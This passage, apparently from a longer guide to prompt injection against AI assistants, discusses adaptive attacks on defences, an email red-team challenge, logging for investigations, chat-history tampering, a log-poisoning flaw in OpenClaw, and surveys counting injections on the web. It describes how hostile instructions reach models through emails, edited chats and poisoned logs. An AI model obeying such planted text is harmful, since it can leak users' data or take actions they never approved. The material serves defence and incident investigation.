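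Independence also fails when attackers adapt. The same researchers built a defence that let through fewer than 0.5 percent of off-the-shelf attacks on AgentDojo. Attackers who could rewrite their injections about 250 times succeeded on up to 10 percent of 40 tasks. The second figure comes from a harder test, because the researchers chose those tasks as known weak spots, and it counts tasks rather than attempts.

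In a public challenge in 2026, people sent 6,000 hostile emails to a test OpenClaw assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody obtained the secret it held (Willison, 2026). If the attempts were independent, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the success rate per attempt would be about 0.05 percent. Willison takes the result as a sign that model training has made these attacks much harder, but says it gives "no guarantees" against a more sophisticated attacker.

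In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, the challenge's organiser, Irarrázaval (2026), considers a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the agent more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once, and suspects that weaker models would have done worse. The challenge covered only email, and the same model failed in all 15 of LivePI's group-chat cases. Someone who relied on the email result for Ana's group would be badly misled.

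### What the logs must contain

For every request, the log should record the exact messages sent to the model, in order, each with its role, source and time. The on-screen conversation can omit text that the model received, as some plugin dashboards did with forged messages, so it can't replace the log. The log should also record the model and its settings, every tool call and its result, approvals, and any edits or deletions. An organisation that runs its own model should also log the token IDs, because the text alone doesn't show whether a typed marker became a special token.

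Suppose Ana's assistant sent her client list to a stranger at 15:10. With such a log, her colleague can find the tool call, read everything the model had received by then, and see that an email from an unknown address entered the history at 15:08. This may not prove that the email caused the action. But if the log recorded only outgoing messages, he couldn't tell an injection from a mistake by the model.

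The assistant shouldn't be able to change its own log, so the log belongs on a separate machine or in storage that only accepts additions. A complete log is a privacy risk because it contains much of Ana's mail and is worth stealing. Her colleague can limit who can read it and delete the text after a fixed period. That period shouldn't be too short, since planted memories can take effect many sessions later. After deleting the text, he could keep the roles, sources and times, and a short code computed from each message to check whether a surviving copy is genuine.

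### Edited chats and poisoned logs

Attackers may delete or edit chat messages, or create new threads, to hide what they did. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems lists this technique as *Manipulate User LLM Chat History* (AML.T0092). Attackers need the victim's login tokens or direct access to the chat interface to use it. MITRE adds that many chat programs, especially on desktop computers, load the history only once, when the user opens it. A prompt that an attacker adds to an ongoing chat may therefore never appear on the victim's screen.

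If a thief used Ana's login to ask for her client list and then deleted the exchange, her chat would look normal to an investigator with no other record. A separate log would still contain the request and the deletion, but both would appear under Ana's name. The log should also record the device and network address behind each request.

MITRE's related entry *Thread* notes that instructions planted in a conversation can keep working as long as the conversation continues, and can affect several people if they share it. An investigator who finds such an instruction should identify everyone who has used the conversation since the instruction appeared.

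Outsiders can also use a log to reach a model. GitLab's advisory *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm, 17 February 2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.13. When a connection closed before it was fully established, the gateway copied parts of the request into its log without cleaning them or limiting their length. Anyone who could reach the gateway over the network could therefore write to the log without authenticating. If an operator later asked an AI model to find a fault using the logs, the model would read the outsider's text.

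An investigator could easily miss such an attack because the outsider never joined a session, so no transcript would contain a message from them. The transcript would show only that the assistant read the gateway's own log, which looks like a trusted source. The provenance record should therefore mark log contents as possibly written by outsiders.

Eye Security, which found the flaw, didn't show that the flaw caused harm. In its test, OpenClaw detected the planted text and didn't act on it. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22438* says the impact is limited if nobody feeds the logs to an AI or other automation. The fix cleans and shortens the logged values. Operators should still treat logs as untrusted and never let software automatically carry out instructions found in them.

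### How often people try this on the web

Khodayari and colleagues made the most detailed count. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The table shows the injections' apparent purposes, and some had more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
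|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems or spoil their output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 |
| Replace the AI's task, with no clear aim | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets or system prompts | 13 |

Website operators placed 78 percent of the injections on their own sites, and only 1.4 percent came from comments and similar posts by users. In the summarising test, small models followed up to 8 percent of injections in plain text, while closed models followed 0.6 percent across all formats. These rates measure changed summaries, so they don't show that any real user was harmed. The count of injections is a minimum, because the search relied on known phrases and would have missed websites that show an injection only to AI agents.

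Prompt injection can also be harmful when its purpose is defensive. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud used prompts to try to get local data from AI agents, as a measure against abuse of its services, and promised in December to stop.

Google searched several monthly snapshots of a web archive and found 32 percent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no totals, so the increase could be small in absolute terms. Most of the injections it found were pranks, experiments, and attempts to influence search results or keep AI agents away. Its search left out most social media.

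Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, described 12 live cases in March 2026, including pages with instructions for agents to buy shoes or send $5,000. Of the injections it detected, 28.6 percent were meant to produce irrelevant output and 14.2 percent to destroy data, but it gave no totals. It rated severity by the attacker's goal, so a crude command to delete a database counts as critical even if no model would obey it. One page was designed to get an AI to approve a fraudulent advertisement, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this had worked on a real review system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two more campaigns, found by the security company Zscaler, one of them a payment scam.

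Some detections are not injection attempts. Microsoft (2026) built a search for emails with invisible characters, which can hide instructions to an AI. It matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day. The messages that Microsoft sampled were phishing emails with no hidden instructions. Their senders had split words such as "funding" with invisible characters to get past spam filters. An earlier version of the search had also matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales.

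Incident databases come closer to measuring harm, though they also include vulnerabilities that attackers may never have exploited. OWASP (2026), a non-profit that ranks software security risks, used such data for its August list of risks to language-model applications. Cyber Security News reports that the data covered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that prompt injection wouldn't make the top ten by incidents alone. It ranked first because OWASP also counted practitioners' votes and gave them about three times the weight of the incident data.

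The public count may understate the risk because security teams work hard to prevent these attacks, as the organisation argues. But the count would also be low if attacks were rare, or if they succeeded and nobody had the logs to recognise them.
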